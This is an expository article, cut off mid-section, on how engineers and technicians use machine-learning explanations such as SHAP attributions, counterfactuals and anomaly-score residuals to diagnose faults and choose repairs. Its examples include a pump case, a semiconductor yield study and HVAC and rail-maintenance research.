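# How human experts use a model's explanation to find a fault and choose a corrective action

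## How an expert gets from an explanation to a repair

Factories, railways and hospitals use machine-learning models to monitor equipment, products and patients for signs of trouble. These models take in measurements and output a number or label, such as a chance of failure, a degree of abnormality or the name of a suspected disease. Hardly anyone can follow the calculation behind the output, so researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have built methods that add an explanation of what the output is based on. The explanation usually goes to an engineer, operator, technician or clinician who knows the monitored system well, may know little about machine learning, and has to decide what to do.

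In industry, this work is part of predictive maintenance, which means servicing a machine when its condition calls for it rather than at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* that the success of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of the alerts than on what operators do in response. Their position paper does not measure the difference. An example shows how many steps follow an alert.

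### From alarm to repair

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a cooling-water pump runs with a standby pump beside it. A model trained on the plant's maintenance records estimates each pump's chance of failing within thirty days and raises an alarm when the estimate passes 0.50. One morning the estimate for the main pump rises from its usual 0.10 to 0.60. The explanation shown next to the alarm attributes 0.30 of the rise to vibration and 0.20 to bearing temperature.

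A technician checks the pump with a handheld meter and gets the same high readings. The pump therefore has two symptoms, or measured departures from normal. The technician then records the pump's vibration frequencies and finds peaks at the rate at which rolling balls would strike a defect in the bearing's outer ring. Once the standby pump has taken over, the technician opens the housing and finds the ring cracked. The crack is the fault, the defective condition that produces the symptoms. The grease around it has dried out because dirt has blocked the line from the automatic lubricator. This loss of lubrication is the cause of the fault. For the corrective action, the technician replaces the bearing, clears the line and inspects the other pumps on the same lubricator, because a new bearing alone would have stopped the alarm only until it cracked too.

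Each of these steps is an inference that could be wrong, and each draws on different knowledge. To get from a reading to a symptom, the technician must know what is normal for this pump at this load and whether the sensor can be trusted. An unusual reading may only reflect unusual use. To get from symptom to fault, the technician must know how pumps break and what signs each kind of damage produces. To get from fault to cause, the technician needs the pump's history, such as who last serviced it, which grease they used and what has changed since. Choosing the action depends on circumstances outside the machine. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine, where a repair has to wait for spare parts, transport, available staff and weather in which people can climb the tower. They doubt that anyone can formalise enough of this context for software to do the planning alone.

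Writers on maintenance divide this process differently. Pashami and colleagues split the technical part into four steps: anomaly detection (whether operation departs from the norm), fault detection (whether the departure is a problem), fault isolation (which component is faulty) and fault identification (how bad the damage is). None of these steps would find the blocked grease line, because they treat the cause of a problem as a separate matter, useful for improving later designs. In the pump's case, the plant needs to know the cause the same day. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey with the same main title as Pashami and colleagues' paper, define fault diagnosis as identifying the cause of a fault. A claim that a tool "supports diagnosis" can therefore mean that it identifies the faulty component, rates how bad a crack is or explains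 what caused the crack.

*Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms* (Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples, 2020) draws on interviews with six experienced technicians at three British railway control centres about 24 difficult faults. It divides each episode into four stages: receiving notice of the fault, checking that it is genuine, diagnosing it, and working out a corrective action. The stages came from earlier work on alarm handling, so the interviews cannot show that technicians would divide the job this way themselves. The checking stage matters because false alarms and floods of simultaneous alarms are a known problem on railways, and an expert who skips it may send a crew onto the track unnecessarily.

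### What an explanation can contain

The explanation in the pump example is a feature attribution, the most familiar kind of explanation, which gives each input a share of the output. Cummins and colleagues reviewed 102 articles on explainable predictive maintenance, gathered in June 2023, and found that SHAP, a method that computes such shares, was used more often than any other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still count feature attribution among the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

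A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input for which the model's output would have been different. Suppose the model's estimate would be 0.20 if the vibration were normal and the temperature stayed high, and 0.30 if the temperature were normal and the vibration stayed high. Both estimates are below the alarm threshold of 0.50, so either change would cancel the alarm. This is useful to know about the model but is a poor guide to maintenance, because a fan aimed at the bearing housing might lower the temperature reading, and with it the estimate, without repairing the cracked ring.

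Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the current one. The technician might see three earlier pumps with similar readings. If the display also includes the fault found in each pump, such as a damaged bearing in two and a shaft misaligned with its motor in the third, the expert sees possible faults by name, which neither an attribution nor a counterfactual provides. Those names come from the people who recorded the earlier repairs. The model has only rated the cases as similar, and pumps with similar readings can have different faults.

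Many plants have too few recorded failures to train a model on, so they use a model of normal behaviour instead. It learns from healthy operation to predict each signal from the others or from its own past. The difference between the predicted and measured values is that signal's error, and the errors are combined into an anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from what the model learned as normal. For the pump, a display of these errors might show vibration at 7 millimetres per second where the model predicted 2.5, the bearing at 82 degrees where it predicted 60, and flow and pressure close to their predicted values. The expert can see which signals are abnormal but must judge whether the abnormality is harmful, because the model was not trained on failures.

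### Where the shares come from

SHAP takes its name from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. In a model the players are the inputs. Let *N* be the set of all *d* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. The share of input *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

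The bracket is the change in output when input *i* joins the inputs already in *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

The pump model's two inputs can be added in only two orders. The model outputs 0.10 with neither reading present (the baseline), 0.30 with high vibration alone, 0.20 with high temperature alone and 0.60 with both.

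| Order | Change when vibration enters | Change when temperature enters |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.50, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the output of 0.60, so they are easy to read as a breakdown of the risk. But they don't show how much of the risk depends on both readings being high. High vibration alone raises the estimate by 0.20 and high temperature alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The formula splits the additional 0.20 evenly between them. A different model with the same baseline that gave 0.40 for vibration alone, 0.30 for temperature alone and 0.60 for both would produce the same shares with no joint effect. A technician might want to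 know which model is running, because vibration and temperature that matter mainly in combination suggest something other than two separate faults.

The calculation also depends on what it means for an input to be absent. A model cannot usually run with a reading missing, so the software has to put something in its place. As Sarpong and Commey explain, one choice is to fill the gap with reference values, regardless of the readings that are present; the figures above do this with the readings of a normal pump. Another is to average the output over the cases that share the readings that are present. The two choices generally agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, and in a pump they seldom are. Suppose that in the plant's records vibration and temperature always rise together, and that one pump in ten shows both. Averaging over the records then gives a baseline of 0.15. Knowing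 that vibration is high now implies that temperature is high as well, so either reading alone gives 0.60, and each receives a share of 0.225. The pump and the model have not changed, but vibration no longer leads. (Causal versions of the Shapley value alter this step again, using a diagram of which variables influence which.)

Software packages make such choices by default, and few displays mention them. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to differing mathematical assumptions, and they want studies to report those assumptions alongside the shares. The order of the bars that an expert at a machine sees on a chart therefore depends partly on the attribution method.

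### Several faults behind the same numbers

Even if the method is settled and the shares are 0.30 and 0.20, the technician still does not know what is wrong with the pump, because several different causes could raise both vibration and bearing temperature.

| Possible fault | A check that would help to tell it apart | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked or worn bearing | Vibration peaks at the bearing's own frequencies; metal in the grease | Replace the bearing, restore lubrication |
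| Shaft out of line with the motor | Strong vibration along the shaft or at twice its speed | Realign pump and motor |
| Impeller out of balance through dirt or erosion | Vibration mostly at the speed of the shaft | Clean, balance or replace the impeller |
| Discharge valve left nearly shut | Low flow with high outlet pressure | Open the valve |
| Loose foundation bolts together with a blocked cooling line to the bearing | Movement at the base; no coolant flow | Tighten the bolts, clear the line |

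The model receives only two readings, so all faults that produce the same two readings lead to the same output and the same shares. A defective sensor or cable could also produce those readings. More inputs would help, and a flow meter would reveal the valve fault at once, but the model still couldn't distinguish faults that agree on all its inputs. The technician most needs to know which fault is present, because the right action ranges from turning a valve by hand to taking the pump apart. The explanation doesn't include this because the calculation never used any information that separates the faults.

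A model can name a fault if engineers have trained it to. Cummins and colleagues describe anomaly detection as a choice between two classes and fault diagnosis as its extension to many. A fault diagnosis model would output "misaligned shaft" with a score, and the attribution would show what that score is based on. The name comes from the labels in the training records, so the model cannot name a fault that nobody has labelled. Where labels are lacking, people link the model's output to a fault afterwards. In a gas compressor framework included in Cummins and colleagues' survey, Steurtewagen and colleagues trained a model to detect a coming fault, used SHAP to find the readings that mattered to its output, and then validated those readings against the written fault reports.

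### How experts diagnose without a model's help

The best-known account of how people find faults in complicated machines comes from a 1974 study by Jens Rasmussen and A. Jensen at Risø, the Danish atomic energy research establishment. They collected records of electronics technicians talking aloud while repairing faulty equipment, and analysed 40 of the records in detail. In 1990, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt published a taxonomy of work that describes the two basic ways of searching that came out of the study.

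In a topographic search, the technician compares the faulty system with a map of the working one, point by point, and judges each measurement good or bad. If the signal is good going into an amplifier and bad coming out, the fault lies between those two points, and the technician narrows that stretch until it contains a single replaceable part. The technician needs to know only what normal looks like, so this method can find faults nobody has seen before. But reducing each measurement to good or bad discards any other clues it might contain.

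In a symptomatic search, the technician compares the pattern of symptoms with the patterns of known faults. The technician may recognize a match immediately, as when a mechanic hears a certain rattle, or find one by working through a table of signs. The technician can also work out how the system would behave if a particular part had failed and compare that with the symptoms, which Rasmussen and colleagues call hypothesis and test. A match can identify the fault in one step, but the technician needs the right pattern, from experience or reasoning, and two simultaneous faults can distort the pattern of symptoms.

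Some kinds of explanation fit these habits better than others. Signal-by-signal errors resemble the good and bad marks of a topographic search, and past cases with their outcomes provide a small set of symptom patterns. Shapley shares fit both habits less well. A large share marks a reading that moved the model's estimate, but that reading need not come from a faulty part or belong to the pattern of a known fault. An expert can translate the shares into these terms, but has to know that the translation is needed.

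*Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) reports that the technicians reasoned carefully from the design of the equipment when measurements were unpleasant or risky to take. In an ordinary workshop, where another measurement was easy to take, they ran through quick routine checks, even when thinking about the readings they already had would have led them to the fault sooner. The paper also draws on records from operators starting up thermal power stations, who were harder to study. These operators rarely quoted instrument readings. They spoke of the state of the plant and the next task, and seemed to know where to look. Rasmussen acknowledges that people can report only the part of their thinking that they can put into words, a well-known weakness of studies that rely on such reports.

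Rasmussen drew a ladder-shaped diagram from these records. On the way up, a person notices that something needs attention, gathers observations, identifies the state of the system and weighs what it means for safety and production. On the way down, the person settles on a target state, chooses a task, plans the steps and carries them out. Only a novice goes through every step. Skilled operators jump from a familiar signal straight to a familiar response, and Rasmussen found detailed conscious reasoning only when the operator recognised that the situation was uncertain or ambiguous. These shortcuts make skilled people fast, but they also make an unusual fault dangerous when it looks like a common one. An explanation that displays "vibration, 0.30" could send the technician directly to the bearing, or it could show that temperature matters too and give the technician a reason to pause.

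How far up the ladder someone must go depends on what the diagnosis is for. Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, distinguishes diagnosis aimed at explanation, compensation, repair and punishment. Once a repair technician has located the broken part, the plan is mostly just to replace it. Rasmussen and colleagues contrast this with the operator of a plant that is still running with a fault, who has to keep up production, protect the equipment and prevent injury, aims that can conflict. That operator cannot separate the diagnosis from the choice of action, because what they need to know depends on what they can still do. In the pump example, the operator may be right to switch to the standby pump within a minute, without knowing whether the bearing or the valve is at fault.

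### Inference to the best explanation

Charles Sanders Peirce called the step from symptoms to a fault "abduction". A person observes something surprising, sees that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Philosophers now more often call this "inference to the best explanation". In that phrase, "explanation" means a hypothesis that would account for the facts, such as a cracked ring, rather than information about a model. The double meaning causes trouble in this field because a display can explain the alarm very well without explaining the shaking.

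Experts infer a fault from its symptoms by abduction, which, unlike deduction, does not guarantee the conclusion. A hot, noisy pump may have a cracked bearing, but a misaligned shaft would cause the same symptoms. How strongly the symptoms favour the bearing depends on how well the alternatives explain them, so an expert who has considered only one hypothesis cannot judge how good it is.

For example, suppose that among past pumps with both readings high, 50 per cent had a misaligned shaft, 30 per cent a damaged bearing and 20 per cent an unbalanced impeller. The alarm and its attribution don't change these proportions, because all three faults produce them. An expert short of time might assume misalignment because it is the most common. Dadashi and colleagues list this habit, called frequency gambling, among the known ways operators cope with too little information. Suppose the technician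 then records the vibration frequencies and finds peaks at the bearing's own frequencies, which appear in 80 per cent of pumps with a damaged bearing and 10 per cent of the others. Multiplying each proportion by the chance of seeing the peaks gives 0.05 for misalignment, 0.24 for the bearing and 0.02 for the impeller. These add up to 0.31, so the probability of a damaged bearing is now 0.24 out of 0.31, or about 77 per cent. The measurement made a damaged bearing the most likely fault because the faults differ in how often they produce these peaks.

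Experts can seldom make every such measurement. Reed and Johnson, in *Analysis of expert reasoning in hardware diagnosis*, studied specialists who repair complex computer hardware and found that the first symptoms are usually not enough to determine the cause of a fault. Thousands of further pieces of data may be available, with time to obtain only a few, so much of the skill lies in choosing which to obtain. The calculation above can also mislead, because it divides all the probability among the faults on the list. If the real cause is a valve that someone left nearly shut, and nobody has thought of valves, the calculation will still rank one of the listed faults as most likely, and the technician will replace a good bearing.

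### Four views of what the explanation should add

In 2023 Pashami and colleagues found no consensus among researchers or practitioners on what kind of explanation maintenance needs. One view is that an explanation only needs to show experts where to look, because they can then find the fault with their existing methods. A stricter view is that it must describe causes, because a repair intervenes in the system, and each input's contribution to a model's output does not predict what an intervention will do. Others want explanations that test the expert's own hypotheses, in the terms of the trade. Sceptics argue that an accurate prediction provides most of the benefit and that an explanation adds little.

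The papers disagree about which experts an explanation helps and which it misleads, and about how to tell whether a pump, a sensor or the model is failing. They also disagree about whether the expert or the software should propose the repair, and about what an operator should see on the screen while the alarm is sounding.

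## The view that the explanation narrows the search and the expert finds the fault

An explanation can help an expert by showing where to look, even if it doesn't identify the fault. Pashami and colleagues consider it unfeasible to analyse by hand all the sensor data that factories now collect. They think explanations help diagnosis mainly by supporting the work people do after the model has finished. A model can compare thousands of measurements across thousands of products and find combinations that no engineer would think to plot. An attribution then reduces the result to a short list of measurements. The expert knows how the machines work, how they break and what people can change about them, and can use that knowledge to work out the mechanism and choose a corrective action.

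On this view, the explanation only has to list the faulty part among entries that the expert can check quickly and easily. The list need not be in the right order, name the fault, describe its cause or propose a repair. A wrong entry would have delayed the technicians in Rasmussen's workshop records by only a few minutes, because they took one quick measurement after another, but the same error could lead an automatic repair system to dismantle a healthy machine.

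The best evidence for this view comes from a semiconductor plant in Switzerland, where engineers used such a list to change how they made a product and then measured the result.

### From 3,614 parameters to two processes

For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes high-power transistor chips in Lenzburg. The chips start as thin slices of silicon, called wafers, which go through 200 processes in batches of 25. These processes include implanting impurities, etching material away and depositing metal. The plant cuts each finished wafer into 62 chips and tests them electrically. Because it learns only then which chips are bad, a low yield could come from any of the 200 processes, or from two machines that cause defects only in combination.

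The company supplied records of 1,197 batches made before April 2019, covering about 1.8 million chips. Each record contained the batch's yield, which is the proportion of tested chips that passed, and 3,614 production parameters, such as the gas pressure in a machine or the number of particles on the wafers. To keep its real yields confidential, the company rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The average was 82.1, and about one batch in ten scored below 65, which the company regarded as poor. Individual parameters revealed little about yield, as only one had a correlation with it stronger than 0.25.

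Senoner and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on 957 of the batches and tested it on the other 240. Its predictions missed the true yield by 6.2 points on average, against 9.1 points for always guessing the mean, so it captured only part of the variation. They then calculated SHAP values. Let $\phi_j^{(i)}$ be the share of parameter *j* in the difference between the predicted yield of batch *i* and the average prediction. Two sums turn these shares into a score for each process:

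$$\Phi_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|,\qquad \Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\Phi_j$$

Here *M* is the number of batches and *P*ₖ is the set of parameters recorded at process *k*. The first formula averages the size of a parameter's share over all batches, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The second adds up these averages for all the parameters of one process to give the process importance.

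Suppose a parameter adds 3 points to the predicted yield of half the batches and subtracts 3 points from the other half. Its average share is zero, but the average size of its share is 3. An engineer would want to find this parameter because it separates good batches from bad ones. Using the average size follows the quality management principle that variation in a product shows that better results are attainable. However, it also means that opposite shares within one process add up instead of cancelling. Two parameters with shares of +2 and −2 in every batch would give their process an importance of 4, although together they leave the prediction unchanged.

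The importance was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes. Process 25, an implantation step with 63 parameters, had the highest importance at 4.18, followed by process 166, an etching step with 173 parameters, at 2.30. Senoner and colleagues stopped at these two processes because the plant was busy, its wafers were expensive, and the company had agreed to test only two actions.

### From two processes to two machines

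The company's engineers could not yet act on the list, because the parameters at both processes were measurements, which nobody could set directly. But they knew that the readings could depend on which machine had done the work. Three machines could carry out process 25 and four could carry out process 166, so the engineers used the ranking of readings to choose among machines, and the plant could act on that choice by rerouting its wafers.

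To compare the machines, Senoner and colleagues went back to the signed shares. For each batch, they added up the shares of all the parameters at the process, then averaged these totals over the batches each machine had handled.

| Process | Machine | Average contribution to predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| 25, implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
| | QI614 | −11.42 |
| | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166, etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
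| | QP212 | +1.57 |
| | QP232 | −12.54 |
| | QP233 | −13.48 |

They selected QI615 and QP212, and the company confirmed that using them would not create a bottleneck. Among the 240 batches held out for testing, those that had passed through both machines averaged yields 22.7 points higher than the rest. Those batches might have differed in other ways, so the company ran an experiment. It divided a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except at the two processes. The table shows each group's yield on the same rescaled measure.

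| | Etching on QP233 | Etching on QP212 (selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Implantation on QI615 (selected) | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points, and changing the etching machine alone raised it by 47.5. The new implantation machine added 12.4 points for wafers that went to the poor etching machine and 0.3 for wafers that went to the good one. The engineers could not have read this from the explanation, which ranked implantation first by process importance and gave the two changes similar average contributions, 15.8 points for implantation and 15.1 for etching.

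Senoner and colleagues explain the reversed order by how often the plant had used each machine. The poor implantation machines had handled more of the past batches than the poor etching machines had, so they accounted for more of the past variation. Senoner and colleagues also note that damaged chips cannot be restored, so the combined effect of the two machines need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Irreversible damage doesn't explain the pattern in the table, though. If the poor etching machine had already ruined many of the chips, the choice of implantation machine should have mattered less for those wafers, but it mattered more. The two poor machines may do extra harm in combination, or six wafers per group may be too few to measure the smaller effect.

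Production experts proposed mechanisms only after the experiment, when the researchers presented the results. They suggested that the two poor implantation machines were prone to particles that make chips fail, and that one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers and damaged the chips at four positions. An engineer could check the second idea by looking for scratches in the same four places on every wafer. So the plant chose its corrective action before anyone had found the fault. It avoided the suspected loader for this process but did not change the loader itself.

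### How much of the gain came from the explanation

The reported 21.7 per cent cut in yield loss comes from comparing the group with both changes to the company's historical average, rather than to the control wafers. On the rescaled measure, the score rose from 82.1 to 86.0. The 47.8-point gap from the control wafers is larger than anything the plant could gain in practice, because those wafers went through the worst machine at both processes, while the plant was already sending many batches through better machines. The experiment is strong evidence that the machines differ, but weak evidence of how much the plant gained by switching. About half of the earlier batches had scored above 85.5, and the standard deviation between batches was 12.3 points, so six wafers from one batch cannot establish an improvement of 3.9 points.

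Hitachi ABB then applied the method to a different chip, whose low yield nobody had been able to explain. The ranking pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers devised an action for each. Yield loss was 51.3 per cent lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This result is more relevant to a plant manager than one from a single batch because it covers ordinary production. But it compares yield loss before and after the actions, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed that summer. The company had also chosen this product because its yield was low, and an unusually low yield often recovers somewhat by itself.

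Comparisons with simpler statistical methods suggest that the model helped. Senoner and colleagues tried a lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak parameters. It kept one parameter from the implantation process and none from the etching process, where the experiment found the larger effect. For the second chip, the lasso kept no parameters, even with squared and combined terms. A single decision tree did not flag QP233, the worst of the etching machines. A random forest, which combines many trees like the main model, identified the same two machines when the same SHAP calculation was applied to it.

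SHAP's contribution is harder to isolate. The engineers needed a ranking from the model, but there are other ways to get one, such as shuffling the values of one parameter and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Senoner and colleagues describe this method but don't test whether it would have produced a different list. They also don't report the simplest alternative, which is to average the yields of the batches that passed through each machine and look for the lowest. The differences between machines were large enough that these averages might have revealed them.

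The experts' contribution is easier to see than SHAP's, because the list led to no action until someone knew that the readings depended on the machine. The experiment then showed that etching mattered far more than implantation for the wafers tested. The study had no comparison group of engineers who worked with the same records for the same time without SHAP. The closest substitute is the company's statement that its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected the two processes behind the second chip's low yield. This suggests that SHAP helped, but nobody recorded how hard the engineers had looked.

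### Faults that the list leaves out

A ranking built from past variation can include only factors that someone recorded and that varied. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature and spoils every product. The temperature never appears in the ranking because the records contain no batches baked at the right temperature. The ranking can also miss poor material from a supplier and manual work that no sensor captures. Process importance is also an average over many batches, so it suits chronic problems better than sudden ones. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (2025) argues that, in injection moulding, a method that describes a model's average behaviour cannot explain the quality of an individual product.

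In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, IBM researchers Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) criticise the use of Shapley values in semiconductor plants more broadly, citing Senoner and colleagues among their examples. They object that these methods pay little attention to the sequence of production steps and measure every share against an arbitrary reference point. The Shapley formula averages over all orders of adding the inputs, but a wafer passes through its processes in one order. Damage at an early step can therefore show up in later readings, and the later step can receive some of the blame. Because some wafers need rework, the number of steps also varies, which a table with the same columns for every wafer represents poorly.

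Their alternative estimates, at each point along a wafer's route, the best final result that the wafer could still achieve. A step's score is the amount by which it worsens that best result:

$$\alpha_k=F(z_k)-F(z_{k-1})$$

Here $z_k$ is the state of the wafer after step *k*, and $F$ is the lowest defect density still attainable from that state. If that density is 2 before a step and 5 after it, the step scores 3. No step can have a negative score, because none can improve on the best that was already possible. Idé and Miyaguchi applied the method to 787 wafers from a plant in Albany, New York. For two wafers they examined closely, the highest scores matched unusually long waits at particular tools, which were a suspected source of the defects. They don't report testing whether shorter waits reduced the defects, so their criticism has less experimental support than the 2022 method, though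 it has a better theoretical basis.

The criticism is also less serious for the choice of machines than for the ranking of processes. If each parameter affects the prediction separately, the reference point cancels out in a comparison of two machines at the same process. It does not cancel out when the parameters' effects depend on each other, but the experiment compared the machines directly, without relying on the shares.

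A simulation shows how a list can hide one fault behind another. In *SHAP Analysis for Diagnosing Anomalies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Figueroa, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) generated artificial production lots with machine signals from one stage and images of wafer defects from the other. They added up the SHAP values for each stage, much as process importance does. When only the first stage was faulty, it accounted for 69 per cent of the total on average, and when only the second was faulty, it accounted for 74 per cent. When both were faulty, the first stage accounted for 78 per cent and the second for 22 per cent. That split would give an engineer even more reason to inspect only the first stage than if it were the only faulty one. Faults at both stages were common in the simulation, occurring in 540 of the 900 low-quality lots used for training.

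In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured how often a short list contains the true cause, using recorded faults from water plants, a building's heating and ventilation, and cloud software. Ranking the signals by how far they had risen from normal put the true cause among the top fifteen in 98 to 100 per cent of the software faults, but in only 35 to 64 per cent of the industrial ones. Control loops are one reason for the difference. If a sensor drifts, the controller may adjust the plant until the sensor reads normally again, and the abnormal readings then appear elsewhere. A more elaborate list, which also considered which signals changed first and which valves or switches had changed state, contained the cause in 63 to 67 per cent of the industrial cases. Neither list uses SHAP, but an expert who checks only the entries on any list cannot find a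 cause that is missing from it.

A calculation shows how such figures could affect an expert's search time. Suppose an engineer would find a fault in 20 hours without help, takes an hour to check each of fifteen entries, and starts over if none of them is the cause. If the engineer checks the entries in random order, the search takes 8 hours on average when the cause is on the list and 35 hours when it isn't.

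| Chance that the cause is on the list | Average search time with the list |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 8.5 hours |
| 64 per cent | 17.7 hours |
| 35 per cent | 25.6 hours |

At 64 per cent the list saves little, and at 35 per cent the engineer would do better without it. All three figures would improve if the list were well ranked, or if the engineer could dismiss some entries at a glance. In practice an expert also has to judge when to stop relying on the list, and neither the shares nor the ranking helps with that.

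Muhammad and colleagues also found support for the other half of the view, that choosing from the list takes knowledge of the system. In one test, they guaranteed that the true cause was among the candidates and gave a language model a short document describing the plant. The model ranked the true cause first 7 to 18 percentage points more often than the best of the other methods given the same candidates. People supplied the knowledge in the document, but the language model did the choosing, so this step may not have to stay with the expert.

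### Engineers' judgements of a short list

An expert can remain unsure even when an explanation lists the right readings. *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* (Meas, Machlev and colleagues, 2022) looked into this with seven heating and ventilation engineers. The model monitored a unit that heats, cools and circulates the air in an Estonian shopping mall, and it could identify five faults, such as a leaking heating valve or a defective fan pressure sensor. Before building a display, the researchers surveyed the engineers about what an explanation should contain. Based on the answers, they classed showing only the relevant readings as critical and showing how much each reading contributed as optional.

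The display that Meas and colleagues built left out readings with below-average SHAP values, unless engineering knowledge connected them with the fault. It plotted the measured values of the remaining readings over several hours and showed each reading's contribution as a percentage. The same seven engineers then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the fault was represented by this display and by two standard SHAP charts, one for a single moment and one for a period of time.

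| Fault | SHAP chart, one moment | SHAP chart, period of time | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan pressure sensor | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Leaking heating valve | 3.1 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The engineers were judging a design that followed their own requests, so a good score was likely. The new display also differed from the charts in several ways, and it may have succeeded more because of the measured values and their history than because of the shorter list. Above all, the engineers rated explanations of faults that the model had already named, and didn't have to find or repair a fault themselves.

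Their comments are more informative than the scores. One engineer objected that the display for the defective pressure sensor gave fan speed more weight than fan pressure. In the paper's worked example of this fault, fan speed contributed 68 per cent and fan pressure 13 per cent. Both readings were on the list, so the wrong order would have mattered little to someone who used it only to decide where to look, but someone who read the percentages as a diagnosis might have started with the fan.

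Another engineer doubted that the valve was leaking. The display showed air warming as it passed a heating coil whose valve was supposed to be shut, which is what a leak would produce. But the temperature sensors might not sit directly before and after the coil, so the air could be picking up heat in a long duct. A visit to the duct could settle the question, which the model's data could not. The same engineer wanted to see the previous day's readings before accepting the pressure sensor fault, in case the building's schedule explained the drop. Both doubts illustrate the work that this view assigns to the expert, and they show that the expert may need information that a short list has removed.

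### Field results since 2025

More recent industrial studies do not repeat the semiconductor experiment. Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied 7,990 plastic mouldings for car windscreens. Experts from LG Electronics first cut the 45 recorded features to 16 that an operator could control. The researchers then used SHAP to select the most important of the 16 and a second method to find a favourable range for each. They report that the defect rate fell from 1.00 per cent to 0.21 per cent with one model and 0.13 per cent with another.

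No machine ran at the recommended settings, however. The researchers counted defects among products the factory had already made that happened to fall within the recommended ranges. The lower figure comes from 3 defects in 2,317 products. Those products may have been better for another reason, such as a better load of plastic, in which case setting other machines to the same values would not help. Unlike the engineers in Lenzburg, the experts applied their knowledge before training, by removing every feature that an operator could not control. The list therefore contained only things an operator could adjust. They also removed the time taken to fill the mould, so a problem during filling could appear on the list only through another feature that varied with filling time.

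Maintenance records are another possible measure. *M2AD* (2025), which describes an anomaly detection system for equipment in Amazon's fulfilment centres, counts an alert as a correct prediction if staff filed a work order between one and seven days later. This tests whether alerts come before trouble, but not whether the technician who answered the work order found the fault faster.

*HardwareDx* (2026) reports a data-centre trial of a model that predicts which component of a faulty computer has failed and prescribes the first repair. The operators randomly assigned machines to this model or to the existing system of fixed rules. With the model, mean repair time was 18.3 per cent shorter for machines with H100 chips (225 repairs) and 16.1 per cent shorter for machines with a newer type of chip (2,567 repairs). This is much better evidence about repairs than the ratings from the shopping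 mall or the selected mouldings. But the model named both the component and the repair, which this view leaves to the expert. To test the short list in the same way, a plant would have to give some technicians an alarm with the list and others the alarm alone, and then time their repairs.

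## The view that an explanation must describe causes

A short list helps as long as the expert can check its entries quickly and the faulty part is among them. Critics of such lists point to cases where the calculation moves the largest share from the faulty part to a healthy one. The resulting chart looks just like a correct one, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the error. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure only association. The results of these methods describe causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that are even more rarely true.

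Because a repair intervenes in the system, these critics want an explanation to identify the part whose behaviour changed and trace the disturbance from there to the alarm. This requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can supply a good enough graph.

### Smearing in contribution plots

Chemical engineers met this problem long before SHAP existed. Since the 1990s they have monitored plants with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns in which readings normally rise and fall together. For each new set of readings, the software finds the closest set that fits these patterns. The difference for each sensor is its residual, and the sum of the squared residuals serves as an anomaly score:

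$$Q=\sum_i r_i^2,\qquad r_i=x_i-\hat{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading of sensor *i* and $\hat{x}_i$ is the value that fits the patterns. When *Q* passes a limit, a contribution plot shows each sensor's $r_i^2$ as a bar, and the operator looks at the tallest bars first. A second score covers readings that follow the usual patterns but are unusually extreme, and it has its own contribution plot. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents run chemical processes during faults, still uses the technique, ranking 42 signals by their contributions to the two scores.

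Suppose two thermometers in the same tank normally agree, and one starts reading 2 degrees too high. The closest pair of equal readings is halfway between the two, so the residuals are 1 and −1 and the bars are the same height. The faulty sensor's error has spread to the other sensor, which engineers call smearing. With three such thermometers and an error of 3 degrees, the residuals are 2, −1 and −1, and the faulty sensor stands out because its bar has a height of 4 while the other two have a height of 1.

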